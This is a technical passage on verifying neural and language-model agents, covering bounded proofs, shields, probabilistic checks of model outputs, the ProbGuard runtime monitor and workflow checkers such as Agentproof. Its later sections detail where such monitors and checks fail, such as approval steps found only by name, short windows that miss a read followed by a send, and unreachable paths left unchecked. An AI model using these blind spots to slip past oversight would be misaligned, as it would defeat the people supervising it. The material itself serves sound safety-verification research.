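The experiment used a version of VerticalCAS, a system that advises a pilot once a second whether to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. It consists of nine networks, each with five hidden layers of 20 ReLU units, and the previous advisory determines which network runs next. Pilots don't all react alike, so the model allows three different accelerations for each advisory. The aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet above the other one, descending towards it at one of four speeds. The two aircraft must be more than 100 feet apart vertically after k seconds.

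The table applies the equations of motion to the slowest of the three pilots, who starts at a distance of 129 feet and accelerates upwards at 8.05 feet per second squared. It assumes that the system advises a climb every second, as in the paper's counterexample.

| Seconds | Descending at 19.5 ft/s | At 22.5 ft/s | At 25.5 ft/s | At 28.5 ft/s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 113.5 | 110.5 | 107.5 | 104.5 |
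| 2 | 106.1 | 100.1 | 94.1 | 88.1 |
| 3 | 106.7 | 97.7 | 88.7 | 79.7 |
| 4 | 115.4 | 103.4 | 91.4 | 79.4 |
| 5 | 132.1 | 117.1 | 102.1 | 87.1 |
| 6 | 156.9 | 138.9 | 120.9 | 102.9 |

The results Akintunde and colleagues describe agree with this. At 19.5 feet per second, the aircraft stayed safe throughout. At 22.5, the tool found a run that reached 97.7 feet after three seconds, and at 28.5, the aircraft spent four seconds in the unsafe zone.

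Each check covered only the state after exactly k seconds. In the last row every distance is above 100 feet, so the check for k = 6 passes at all four speeds, including the three at which the aircraft had come too close earlier. A bounded proof in the usual sense requires the checks for k = 1 to 6 to pass together. The paper's logic can express that combined check, but the reported experiments tested each k separately.

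Finding a failure was much quicker than proving safety. The tool can split the problem into 3ᵏ smaller programs, one for each sequence of pilot reactions. Solving these one at a time, it found each failure within 2.3 seconds. Proving safety over a five-second horizon took 434 to 512 seconds, and over a six-second horizon 27 to 36 minutes. Running eight programs in parallel cut the six-second proofs to between 9 and 14 minutes. When the tool put the whole problem into a single program, all four six-second checks reached the two-hour time limit.

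The checks cover only the first six seconds of the encounter, but the aircraft start 25 seconds away from losing horizontal separation. A vertical distance under 100 feet is a near miss only if the aircraft are also close horizontally. The checks therefore show that the advisory networks can let the vertical distance get too small early on, but not whether a collision could follow.

### Agents with memory

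The ReLU networks described so far choose each action from the current observation alone. A recurrent network also has memory in the form of a hidden state, a list of numbers that it updates with each new observation. *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, by Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues (2019), replaced such a network with an equivalent one that has no memory, which works when the input length is fixed.

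Take a network with one hidden number h, which starts at 0 and changes by the rule new h = max(0, h + x) when the observation x arrives. After three observations,

> h = max(0, max(0, max(0, x₁) + x₂) + x₃)

This is an ordinary network with three layers, one for each observation, and it receives all three observations at once. It gives the same answer as the recurrent network on every sequence of three observations. A sequence of four needs a different network with one more layer. An agent acts at every step, so the program for an eight-step run contains eight networks, one for each sequence length from one to eight.

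Observations that arrive late have to pass through the earlier layers unused. Akintunde and colleagues compared two ways of doing this. The first multiplies every observation by its weights at the start and carries the results forward. Because the network had 16 hidden units, this turns each observation's two numbers (angle and speed) into 16. The second carries the two raw numbers and multiplies them only at the layer that uses them. At eight steps the first method needed 11,130 variables and the second 4,970. The second was faster in every test of four steps or more, in one case taking 0.7 seconds instead of 693.

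The task was the pendulum again, with the torque restricted to −1 or 1. The pendulum started upright or leaning slightly right, and the rule was that after n steps it must not lean more than a given angle to the left. From these starts, it goes furthest left if it begins upright and at rest and every push is to the left, so the rule cannot fail until the angle this produces exceeds the allowed one. The second column of the table gives this furthest angle, and the other columns give the solver's times with the faster method.

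| Steps | Furthest left that any agent could push it | Time, limit of 18 degrees | Time, limit of 2.6 degrees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.4 degrees | 0.004 s | 0.014 s |
| 2 | 1.3 degrees | 0.06 s | 0.25 s |
| 3 | 2.7 degrees | 0.25 s | 0.13 s |
| 4 | 4.5 degrees | 2.2 s | 0.20 s |
| 5 | 7.0 degrees | 10 s | 0.29 s |
| 6 | 10.2 degrees | 14 s | 0.36 s |
| 7 | 14.2 degrees | 32 s | 0.48 s |
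| 8 | 19.1 degrees | 0.69 s | 0.70 s |

For the limit of 2.6 degrees, Akintunde and colleagues published a counterexample at step 3, in which the agent pushes left three times from rest. The exact equations confirm it and also show that even if the agent pushed right at every later step, the pendulum would still lean more than 2.6 degrees at each step through step 8. The rule therefore fails at every n from 3 to 8.

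With the limit of 18 degrees, step 8 is the first at which any agent could break the rule. A proof for seven steps is correct, but it would also hold for an agent that always pushes left, so it shows nothing about what this network learned. The chip engineers' rule that a proof must at least be longer than the latency guards against the same mistake. The solving time drops from 32 seconds at step 7 to 0.7 seconds at step 8. Counterexamples usually take less time to find than proofs, so this suggests that the solver found one at step 8.

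### Errors that grow with the number of steps

The programs above treat the network exactly, but the pendulum's environment was a trained approximation. Akintunde and colleagues noted in 2018 that the effect of this approximation grows with the number of steps, so longer checks need finer approximations. In each of the three steps printed in their counterexamples, the new speed is 0.004 to 0.005 higher than the exact equations give, which is more than rounding can explain. If that error stayed the same for eight steps and nothing corrected it, the angle would be off by about 0.008 radians, which is more than the smallest limit in the eight-step checks (π/500, or about 0.006).

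A proof with such an environment applies to a pendulum with slightly different dynamics. The paper allows any measure of the approximation's quality, including its average error on a sample of states, which does not bound the worst-case error. To get a result that holds for the real system, an engineer would have to bound the worst-case error and let the model's next state be any state within that distance of the predicted one, which widens the set of possible states at every step.

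Many faster tools deliberately accept a similar widening. They keep a lower and an upper limit for each variable instead of solving for exact states, and push these limits through the network and the environment one step at a time. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* by Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025) extends this to agents with memory by also carrying limits on the hidden state forward. The limits always contain the true states, so this is a sound abstraction. If the limits include states that break the rule, the result is only "unknown".

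Limiting each coordinate separately can greatly overestimate where a system can go. Consider a system that rotates a point by 45 degrees around a centre at each step, where the point starts anywhere in an upright square that extends 1 unit from the centre in each direction. After eight steps the square is back where it began, and no coordinate ever exceeds 1.42. But separate limits on each coordinate describe an upright box, and the smallest upright box that contains the square after one step is 1.41 times as wide as the square. The next step rotates the whole box, including corners the point can never reach, so the box widens by the same factor again.

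| Steps | Largest coordinate possible | Limit that the box method gives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 6 | 1 | 8 |
| 8 | 1 | 16 |

If the rule is that no coordinate may exceed 5, the box method proves it for four steps and returns "unknown" from the fifth step on, even though the system never breaks the rule. More refined methods lose precision more slowly because they keep track of some of the relationships between variables.

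Hosseini and colleagues also use the limits to reduce the computation needed for exact solving. If the limits show that the input to a ReLU unit is between 1 and 4, the unit is certainly on, and the program doesn't need a 0-or-1 variable for it. This removes the most variables in the early steps, when the limits are tight, and fewer in later steps, because as the limits widen, fewer units are certain to be on or off.

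### Proofs for all time

None of the experiments described so far settled a question for runs of every length. The 2018 paper described a way to do this by finding a completeness threshold, a number n such that allowing one more step adds no new reachable states. Akintunde and colleagues pointed out that such an n may not exist, and their tool didn't search for one. For example, a pendulum with real-valued angles can keep reaching new states indefinitely, even if they differ only slightly from the old ones.

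An inductive argument avoids this, because it only has to show that the system cannot leave a region in one step. Hosseini and Lomuscio (2023), in *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, gave the first such check for recurrent agents. Their algorithm takes a safe region and computes every action the network could choose after any sequence of observations, of any length, from inside that region. It then checks whether any of those actions could take the environment out of the region. If none could, a system that starts inside the region stays there forever.

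The check is sound, meaning that a positive answer is always right, but it can fail to prove that a safe system is safe. Suppose a room at temperature x loses one degree each step, and a network with a single ReLU unit adds max(0, 20 − x)/2 degrees. The region is 15 to 25 degrees. A room at 15 degrees goes to 16.5, one at 25 goes to 24, and one at any temperature in between also stays in the region, so the region is safe for all time.

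The possible actions range from 0 to 2.5 degrees of heating. The algorithm as written combines every state in the region with every action in the set, including 15 degrees with no heating, which leads to 14, and 25 degrees with full heating, which leads to 26.5. The network never chooses those actions in those states, but the check still fails. Choosing another region doesn't help, since the only one that passes is the single temperature of 18. The check can be fixed by keeping each action tied to the state that caused it. This is easy for this network, which has no memory. A recurrent network's action also depends on its hidden state, so the engineer needs an invariant about the hidden state too. Otherwise the solver may start from a hidden state that no run could have produced.

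Hosseini and Lomuscio reported no experiments in their 2023 paper, a short extended abstract. The 2025 paper by Hosseini and colleagues includes experiments on tasks from Gymnasium and PettingZoo, two public collections of test environments for one agent and for several. Its method handles several agents with memory, environments that can respond in more than one way, and agents that see only part of the state. It also accepts any rule in linear temporal logic, a standard language for statements with "always", "eventually" and "until", such as "the agent reaches its target and then stays there".

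Hosseini and colleagues prove that rules about a fixed number of steps are always decidable in this setting and that rules without a bound are not. For the second group they adapt methods from hardware:

- Simple paths are runs that never visit the same state twice, and the length of the longest serves as a threshold, like the recurrence diameter of a circuit. For a system whose states never repeat exactly, this search may go on forever.
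- A lasso is a run that ends in a repeating loop, the kind of counterexample that refutes an "eventually" rule. In the 2018 paper's example of a cart on a track, a cart that runs off the end goes back to the end with speed zero. If the network keeps pushing it outwards, the same state recurs at every step, and the cart never gets back to the middle.
- Inductive invariants work as in the room example and can prove that the system always stays safe.

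The paper describes its procedures for unbounded rules as sound or complete, but because the problem is undecidable, none can be both for every system. For bounded rules, it reports that its exact method was faster than earlier tools in every test, by a factor of up to about ten. It also reports the first experiments in which a tool determined whether agents with memory satisfy unbounded rules. Its guarantees cover piecewise-linear systems, so if the physics includes a sine, even a proof for all time applies only to an approximation of the system.

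Exact encoding also limits the size of the agent, because a bounded program contains a copy of the whole network for each step. This is manageable for a network of 16 units or for VerticalCAS's 100-unit networks, but infeasible for a language model with billions of weights.

### Checking ahead while the agent runs

A bounded check can also run while the agent operates, in a component usually called a shield. Before each action, the shield searches a few steps ahead from the current state in a model of the environment. It allows the action only if at least one continuation follows the rule for all of those steps. The shield doesn't use the network's internals, so it works with networks of any size, but it requires an accurate model of the environment and enough time to search before every action.

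Looking ahead too short a distance can let the agent into a state from which nothing can save it. Take the cart from the 2018 paper, which weighs one kilogram and runs without friction on a track 10 metres long. Let the agent push forward, coast or brake with a force of one newton for one second at a time, and let the rule be that the cart never passes the 9-metre mark. A shield that looks two steps ahead allows the following run:

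| Second | Action | Position | Speed | What the shield sees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | push | 0.5 m | 1 m/s | safe |
| 2 | coast | 1.5 m | 1 m/s | safe |
| 3 | push | 3 m | 2 m/s | safe |
| 4 | push | 5.5 m | 3 m/s | braking next would reach 8 m, so safe |
| 5 | brake | 8 m | 2 m/s | no action keeps the rule for two steps |
| 6 | brake | 9.5 m | 1 m/s | past the mark |

At second 5 the shield rejects every action, and even the best one breaks the rule a second later. A shield that checks three steps ahead would have rejected the push at second 4, because it would have predicted 5.5, 8 and 9.5 metres.

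Three steps are enough for a run of any length that starts at rest at the beginning of the track. A cart moving at 2 metres per second or less can stop within the time the shield checks. At 3 metres per second, the cart's position always ends in .5, so if it is within 9 metres after two seconds of braking, it is at 8.5 metres or less. It then stops in the third second after moving another half metre. The shield never lets the cart reach 4 metres per second, because that takes at least 8 metres of track, and one second of full braking would then carry it to at least 11.5 metres.

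How far ahead the shield must look depends on how long the cart takes to stop, not on how long it runs. A heavier cart, or one with a higher top speed on a longer track, would need a shield that looks further ahead. Some actions, such as deleting a file that has no copy, cannot be undone by any later action, so the shield has to treat the action itself as the violation and block it one step ahead.

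## Model checking the choices of a language model

The proofs about the gate hold whatever the language model chooses, so they do not account for the model making some choices far more often than others. A language model is too large to encode exactly, but a checker can treat the network as a black box, supplying inputs and building a system of states and steps from the outputs. Language models usually sample their output from computed probabilities, so this system needs probabilities too.

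### Bounds on probability

A Markov chain is a set of states in which each state has a fixed probability for every possible next state. These probabilities depend only on the current state, not on how the system got there. For example, an agent might always be in one of three states: clear if its notes contain no private text, exposed if they do, and leaked if private text has gone out.

| From | To clear | To exposed | To leaked |
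| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Exposed | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Leaked | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A bounded probabilistic property is a statement such as "with probability at least 0.95, no leak happens within k steps". The usual formal language for such statements is probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL). To check one on this chain, we compute the probability of each state one step at a time. The agent starts clear, so after one step it is exposed with probability 0.1. After two steps it has leaked with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and it is exposed with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.15.

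| Steps | Clear | Exposed | Leaked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.840 | 0.150 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.801 | 0.174 | 0.025 |
| 4 | 0.773 | 0.185 | 0.042 |
| 5 | 0.751 | 0.188 | 0.061 |

The property holds for k = 4, where the probability of no leak is 0.958, and fails for k = 5, where it is 0.939. An ordinary bounded check, which corresponds to requiring a probability of exactly 1, would already fail at k = 2 with the counterexample clear, exposed, leaked.

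For a finite chain, a checker can also compute the probability of ever leaking, written c from the clear state and e from the exposed state. The first two rows of the transition table give c = 0.9c + 0.1e and e = 0.3c + 0.6e + 0.1. The first equation gives c = e, and the second then gives e = 1. An agent that runs forever is therefore certain to leak, even though the four-step property holds. Model checkers such as Storm and PRISM solve such equations for chains with very many states.

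### Following the likeliest words

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing a probability for every token in its vocabulary before each one. In *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) turn this process into a Markov chain. In their tool, LLMCHECKER, each state is a piece of text and each step adds one token. A bound of five steps therefore covers five tokens, which is a few words and much less than one action of an agent.

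With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a language model can generate about 3 × 10²² different texts in five steps. LLMCHECKER therefore keeps only the most likely tokens at each step, adding them in order of probability until their total reaches a threshold α or it has m tokens. If the probabilities are 0.6, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.05, α is 0.9 and m is at least 3, the tool keeps the first three tokens, which total 0.95, and sends the remaining 0.05 to an extra "rest" state where the run ends. A separate function scores each text, for example by counting male and female words. The model checker Storm then computes the probability of reaching a text whose score meets a given condition.

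This pruning is practical because language models put most of their probability on a few tokens. On 153 prompts, the three most likely tokens held more than 90% of the probability on average for Google's Gemma models, while Llama 2 needed more tokens to reach the same total.

| Start of the text | Event | Model | α | m | Tokens | States | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
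| "The player won because" | male-leaning text | Mistral 7B | 0.8 | 15 | 5 | 255,085 | 3.65% |
| | | Llama 2 7B | 0.8 | 15 | 5 | 188,108 | 0.03% |
| "Lolita, light of my life," | close match to the novel | Gemma 7B | 0.9 | 5 | 5 | 1,823 | 33% |
| | | Gemma 2B | 0.9 | 5 | 5 | 1,843 | 6% |
| "The exam was" | positive sentiment | Gemma 7B | 0.9 | 5 | 4 | 185 | 10% |
| | | Llama 2 7B | 0.9 | 5 | 4 | 690 | 1% |
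| "Our story" | readable throughout | Gemma 2B | 0.6 | 3 | 10 | 3,906 | 1.58% |

Computing the Mistral result for five tokens took more than 13 hours. The probability of male-leaning text was 0 for Gemma 7B and the older model BERT, but neither produced useful output from that prompt.

These probabilities are exact for the pruned chain. For the language model they are lower bounds, because the texts in the rest states might also contain the event. If the tool keeps exactly α at every step, the complete texts that remain after L steps have total probability α^L. It often keeps more, because the last token it adds takes the total past α, but it can keep less if it reaches the limit of m tokens first. The table shows how much probability the tool loses if it keeps exactly the given share at every step.

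| Kept at each step | Lost after 5 tokens | 10 tokens | 32 tokens | 100 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 92% | 99.4% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 67% | 89% | 99.9% | over 99.99% |
| 90% | 41% | 65% | 97% | 99.997% |
| 99% | 5% | 10% | 28% | 63% |

With α at 0.8, Mistral's true probability of male-leaning text could be anywhere from 3.65% to about 71%. The ten-token result for "Our story" used an α of 0.6 and may cover only a percent or two of what the model could write.

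Gross and colleagues also tried different settings on two-token texts from Gemma 2B. Raising m from 9 to 32,000 increased the number of states from 499 to 9,637 and the measured probability from 0.4% to 0.5%. The rare tokens therefore accounted for about a fifth of the measured probability, although rounding makes that share uncertain. When they replaced "player" in the prompt with synonyms, "athlete" and "champ" led to male-leaning text much more often than "contestant" and "jock" did, so a result for one prompt may not hold for a near-identical one.

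The lost probability is less of a problem if the tool also reports an upper limit. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) always extends the most likely unfinished text next and tracks three totals: the probability of finished responses that follow the rule, of finished responses that break it, and of everything unresolved. The true probability of following the rule is at least the first total and at most the sum of the first and third. These limits are valid no matter when the search stops.

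Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on responses of up to 16 or 32 tokens. They called a prompt risky if the chance of a response that breaks the rule was above 10%. For toxic text, the lower and upper bounds on the probability that Gemma 3 12B gives a harmless response averaged 3% and 32%, which was enough to classify 281 of 300 prompts as risky. Random sampling with the same budget classified only 52. For insecure code, between 120 and 161 of the 300 prompts stayed undecided, depending on the model. They note as a limitation that the search grows with response length. An agent's tool call can run to 100 tokens, and a whole task to many thousands.

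### One prompt for each state of the task

A checker can avoid the tree of texts by treating each whole action as one step. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) models the task as a Markov decision process, which gives the probability of each possible next state for each action the agent could take. The policy is the rule that picks the action, and it is memoryless if it uses only the current state.

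Their tool starts at the task's first state and writes it into a fixed prompt. One prompt describes an icy 4 × 4 grid with holes, gives the agent's position and requests a single word: LEFT, DOWN, RIGHT or UP. A parser turns the model's reply into an action. The tool adds the states this action can lead to, queries the model in each of them, and continues until it finds no new states. With one action fixed in every state, the decision process becomes an ordinary Markov chain, which the tool passes to Storm. The chain stays small because the tool never visits states that the policy can't reach.

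Gross and colleagues tested five small open models on three tasks. A taxi must not run out of fuel, a walker on the ice must not fall into the water, and a trader must not go bankrupt. They compared the models with a small network trained by trial and error on each task. The table gives the probability that the failure ever happens.

| Policy | Taxi, no fuel | Ice, falls in | Trader, bankrupt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
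| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0 | 0.98 | no result within 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3n | 1 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained network | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |

The chains had 6 to 11 states for the taxi, 4 to 17 for the ice and 48 to 691 for the trader. Running the language models took most of the time. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, took more than four hours for the 17 states on the ice.

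These results have no step limit. Mistral's 0 on the ice means that it never falls into a hole, however many steps it takes. But it also never reaches the goal, because its chain has only four states and the goal is six moves from the start. A policy that always answers UP would produce exactly four states and ten transitions, because it would bump against the top edge and slide sideways along the top row, where there are no holes.

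The guarantee also depends on things the tool holds fixed, including the prompt and the parser. The taxi prompt gives the position and fuel level but leaves out the passenger, and any change in wording could change the answers. The parser can substitute a default action when it can't read a reply. DeepSeek-R1 gave two faulty answers over the taxi's six states, so its perfect score may be partly due to the default action.

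The third is decoding, the way the program picks each token. Gross and colleagues fixed the random seeds so that the same prompt always gives the same answer, because their software didn't give access to the token probabilities. A deployed agent may sample a new answer each time. Suppose a run passes through ten states, and in each one the model picks a harmful action one time in 20. A check that uses one fixed answer per state has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of finding no harmful action, in which case it reports a probability of 0 that a run includes one. If the agent samples a new answer in each state, about 40% of runs would include one.

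### A chain learned from recorded runs

Both tools by Gross and colleagues build their chains by querying the language model. The monitor *ProbGuard* instead estimates a chain from recorded runs of the whole agent, so it needs neither the model's token probabilities nor a formal model of the environment. Of the 38 studies that Dantas and colleagues reviewed, only *ProbGuard* relied on probabilistic methods.

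An expert first chooses a few true/false conditions that matter for safety. For a household robot that must not leave the stove unattended for ten minutes, the conditions are whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away for ten minutes. Each combination of these is a state. The method then counts how often the recorded runs move from one state to another. In the example, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times and turned the stove on next in 31 of those cases, a probability of 17%. The method also adds one to the count of every physically possible transition, so that transitions missing from the records don't get a probability of 0.

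While the agent works, the monitor finds the agent's current state in the chain and computes the probability that the rest of the run will stay safe. If that probability falls below a threshold, the monitor can stop the agent or add a warning to its prompt. A higher threshold makes the monitor stricter. Rules with a deadline need a countdown as part of the state. For a car that must move off within 100 control cycles of a green light, the countdown has 103 possible values, which multiplies the size of the chain.

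Without the monitor, the household agent, which ran on GPT-4o mini, broke its safety rules in 41% of runs and completed the task in 59%.

| Response to a predicted violation | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop the agent | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop the agent | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Add a warning to the prompt | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

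The warning times come from a different test, on Apollo, a self-driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written rules and contains no language model. At a threshold of 0.3, the monitor raised no false alarms in six kinds of safe scenario. It warned of violations up to 15.8 seconds ahead, but less than a second ahead in three of the seven violation scenarios. At 0.5, it raised false alarms in 75% of the safe scenarios. At 0.7, the longest warning was 38.7 seconds, but the monitor raised false alarms in every safe scenario.

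*ProbGuard* also includes a theorem that, after enough recorded runs, the estimated probability of staying safe is within 0.1 of the true probability, with 95% confidence. The household tasks need 530 to about 100,000 runs. Driving needs 185 to 1,016 runs, but only for a weaker guarantee that covers one property. A car stays in the same state more than 99.9% of the time, so the runs contain few examples of the transitions that matter, and small errors in the estimated probabilities of those transitions have a large effect on the result.

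The experiments used 30 runs per task or scenario. The figure of 185 runs is what Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on the error of a proportion estimated from a sample, requires for a single probability. With 30 runs, the inequality allows an error of about 0.25. If the estimated chance of staying safe is 0.4, the true chance could be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.65, a range that includes both the 0.3 and 0.5 thresholds. The test results show that such rough estimates can still be useful, but the theorem doesn't apply to them.

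Even with unlimited data, the theorem would cover only errors in the counts. It assumes that the chosen conditions contain everything about the past that affects the future. In the stove example they don't, because a robot that has been away for one minute is in the same state as one that has been away for nine. The chain also describes the agent as it behaved in the recorded runs, and the agent may behave differently once the monitor adds a warning to the prompt.

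### Why a transcript never repeats

Memoryless prompts and hand-picked conditions both give chains whose states recur. In most language-model agents, however, the model receives the whole transcript at each step (the instructions, its own earlier messages and every tool result). The transcript only gets longer, so a run never returns to an earlier state. The recurrence diameter, which is the length of the longest path without a repeated state, is not a useful threshold here because no path repeats a state.

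A context window, the maximum number of tokens a model can take in, makes the system finite again. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) describes a language model with a vocabulary of T tokens and a window of K tokens as a Markov chain whose states are all texts of up to K tokens. Its toy model has two tokens, 0 and 1, and a window of three, which gives 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states. Each new token lengthens the text until the window is full, so a run never returns to the six shorter states after leaving them. From then on, the model drops the oldest token whenever it adds one, so the run moves among the eight full-length states and can revisit them.

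The log in the gate example is a small window of the same kind, with eight entries that each take one of three values. GPT-3, from 2020, had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a window of 2,048, which gives about 10⁹⁶²⁸ states. If every token always has some chance of appearing, the De Bruijn argument from the gate example applies again, and a run can visit every full window without repeating one. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) points out that real language is much more restricted, because only a few tokens make sense after any text. But even if only ten tokens could follow at each position, its estimate would still give GPT-3 about 10²⁰⁵² contexts. A checker that ignored all other tokens would also leave out some probability at every step, as LLMCHECKER does.

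The diameter, the largest number of steps needed to get from one state to another, is small by comparison. The model can produce any full window by writing its tokens in order, so 2,048 steps are enough to reach every one. This makes 2,048 tokens a valid completeness threshold for a rule about what the window contains, but the threshold isn't useful. Every text has a nonzero probability, so the model can produce any forbidden text that fits in the window, and an ordinary check is certain to find a counterexample. A useful check would measure how probable the forbidden text is, which can't be determined from the diameter. The three-state chain can reach all of its states within two steps, but its probability of a leak keeps rising at every later step.

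Temperature, a decoding setting that controls how often a model picks unlikely tokens, also affects how a chain behaves over long runs. At a temperature of 1, the toy model of Zekri and colleagues needed about 300 steps before its probabilities no longer depended on its starting state. At 2 it needed 30 steps, and at 0.2 the probabilities had still not settled after a million steps.

An engineer can replace the transcript with a few facts about it, such as whether the agent has read a private file. States then repeat, and an invariant like the flag gate's can cover runs of any length. But two transcripts with the same facts can lead the model to different choices. The engineer therefore has to either allow every action in that state, as the gate model and most checkers of agent workflows do, or estimate each action's probability from recorded runs and accept the error in the estimate.

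## Proofs about the plans, workflows and tool calls of language-model agents

A checker that allows for any output from the language model needs neither token probabilities nor recorded runs. Like the proofs about the gate, its proof covers only the software around the model. The checker can examine a plan the model has finished writing, a fixed workflow the model moves through, or each action just before it runs.

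### Checking a finished plan

Some agents write out a whole plan before they act. The plan is a finite trace, and a program can check most rules in one pass. To check that the agent sends nothing after reading private data, for example, the program goes through the actions in order, records whether a private read has occurred, and reports the first send after it. The time this takes is proportional to the plan's length.

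*AgentVerify* (2026), a checker for agents' actions, gives the number of operations needed to check a rule in linear temporal logic as the length of the trace times 2 to the power of the length of the rule. Its longest rules have 12 parts, so checking one against a trace of 10,000 steps takes at most about 41 million elementary operations, which a laptop can do in about a second.

This result covers one plan, and only if the agent carries it out as written. If an action returns an error and the model departs from the plan, the result does not cover the rest of the run.

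The published test of *AgentVerify* used traces of completed runs, in which an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo, with 15 tools, worked through 15 scenarios of 8 to 42 steps. The trace checker gave the right verdict 86.67% of the time, compared with 80% for the best alternative. If these are percentages of the 15 scenarios, the checker got 13 right and the alternative 12. Checking a finite trace against a formula is exact, so the wrong verdicts probably come from the formulas or from the step that maps raw events to the checker's roughly 120 states.

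Checking takes a lot of computation when actions in the plan can have more than one outcome. If each action can succeed or fail, a plan of n actions has 2ⁿ possible runs. The number of states depends on how much of each run's history the checker has to store.

| Actions in the plan | Possible runs | States if only one fact about the past matters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 32 | 12 |
| 30 | about 1 billion | 62 |
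| 100 | about 10³⁰ | 202 |
| 500 | about 10¹⁵⁰ | 1,002 |

The last column counts states, each made up of the agent's position in the plan and one true/false fact, such as whether a read has occurred. Runs that agree on both merge into one state. A checker that records which actions failed can't merge any runs, so it needs one final state per run. Real plans usually fall in between. If a coding agent edits 40 files and the safety of a later step depends on which edits succeeded, there are about a trillion combinations.

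Dantas and colleagues report, from a systematic search run in May 2026, that existing verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions. They estimate that software engineering tasks take 100 actions or more and autonomous research 500 or more. They attribute the gap to exponential growth in the number of states, and add that a language model can choose among about 100,000 tokens at each step. The number of tokens affects a checker that follows the model's text, but a checker whose steps are tool calls branches only over the tools and arguments it distinguishes.

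The figure of 5 to 30 also mixes different kinds of systems. Two of the three systems the survey cites for it, AgentSpec and Agent-C, check actions one at a time while the agent runs, and the survey's comparison lists AgentSpec's overhead per action as constant. For such a system, the figure probably describes the tasks its developers tested rather than a limit of the method.

The third, VerifyLLM, prompts a language model to check a robot's plan before it runs, a few actions at a time. It worked best with a window of five actions. A window that short can't include both a read at action 1 and a send at action 6, so the check can't connect them. The gate with the eight-entry log has the same fault.

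### Checking a fixed workflow

Many developers fix part of an agent's plan in advance by writing a workflow, a graph whose nodes are steps such as "call the model", "run this tool" or "ask a person", and whose edges show which step may follow which. The model chooses among the edges at a branch but can't add new ones. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) extracts this graph automatically from code written with any of four common agent libraries and checks every path through it.

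To check a rule about the order of actions, the tool turns the rule into an automaton, a small machine that processes the actions one by one. For the private-file rule, the automaton starts in the state "no read" and switches permanently to the state "read" when a read occurs. A send in the state "read" is a violation. The tool then searches the reachable pairs of workflow node and automaton state for violations.

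In an example workflow with six nodes, the agent can go from "plan" to "search" or "send" and then back to "plan", or it can go from "plan" to "read private file", then "summarise", then "end".

| Node | Reachable before a read | Reachable after a read |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plan | yes | no |
| Search | yes | no |
| Send | yes | no |
| Read private file | no | yes |
| Summarise | no | yes |
| End | no | yes |

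However many times the agent loops between "plan" and "search", it returns to the same two pairs. The tool marks each pair when it first reaches it and stops when it finds no new ones, here after six pairs. Because "send" never occurs together with "read", no run of any length breaks the rule. If the developer adds an edge from "summarise" back to "plan" so that the agent can revise its work, the pair of "plan" and "read" becomes reachable, and then the pair of "send" and "read". The tool then returns the path plan, read, summarise, plan, send.

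With V nodes and Q automaton states, there are at most V × Q pairs, so the amount of computation doesn't depend on the length of the runs. A rule with a deadline needs a bigger automaton, with k + 2 states for a deadline of k steps. For example, "within 3 steps of fetching personal data, anonymise it" needs five states.

The search treats every branch as one the model might take, so the tool may report a path that the program's own conditions rule out. Xavier and colleagues didn't measure how often this happens.

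They tested 18 workflows with 5 to 12 nodes. They wrote these themselves and included known kinds of mistake, so the failure rates don't show how common such mistakes are in deployed agents. Five workflows had defects in the graph itself, such as a step with no way out. The search also found a missing review step in a workflow where ten random runs had all avoided the faulty path. Checking the structure of artificial graphs with 5,000 nodes took about a tenth of a second.

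Ten of the 18 workflows had no step at which a person approves anything. The other eight passed this check, but it requires only that such a step exist somewhere in the graph, so an agent might still have a route around it. An optional version deletes every human step and searches again. If the agent can still reach a sensitive tool, a path without approval exists. Both versions depend on recognising human steps, and for one of the four libraries the checker looks for the word "human" in the step's name, so it would count a model step named "humanize_draft" as a human step.

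Another check tests whether the agent can get from every reachable node to an exit. One of the test workflows, a brainstorming session in which agents take turns forever, failed it. The six-node workflow above passes, but this doesn't prove that the agent will ever reach an exit, since it might still alternate between "plan" and "search" forever.

Verification takes still more computation when several agents work at the same time, because each can be at any node while the others act. Two workflows of 12 nodes have 144 combined positions, and five have 248,832. Dantas and colleagues found two studies that verified teams of agents, and both merged the team into a single state machine.

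### When the agent writes its own plan

Most agents have no fixed workflow, because the model chooses each action after seeing the result of the last. An engineer can draw a finite graph for such an agent, with a model node and edges from it to every tool and back. The graph covers every plan that the agent could write with those tools. But it allows the tools in any order, so it violates any rule that forbids using two available tools in a particular order. For example, the path model, read, model, send breaks the private-file rule.

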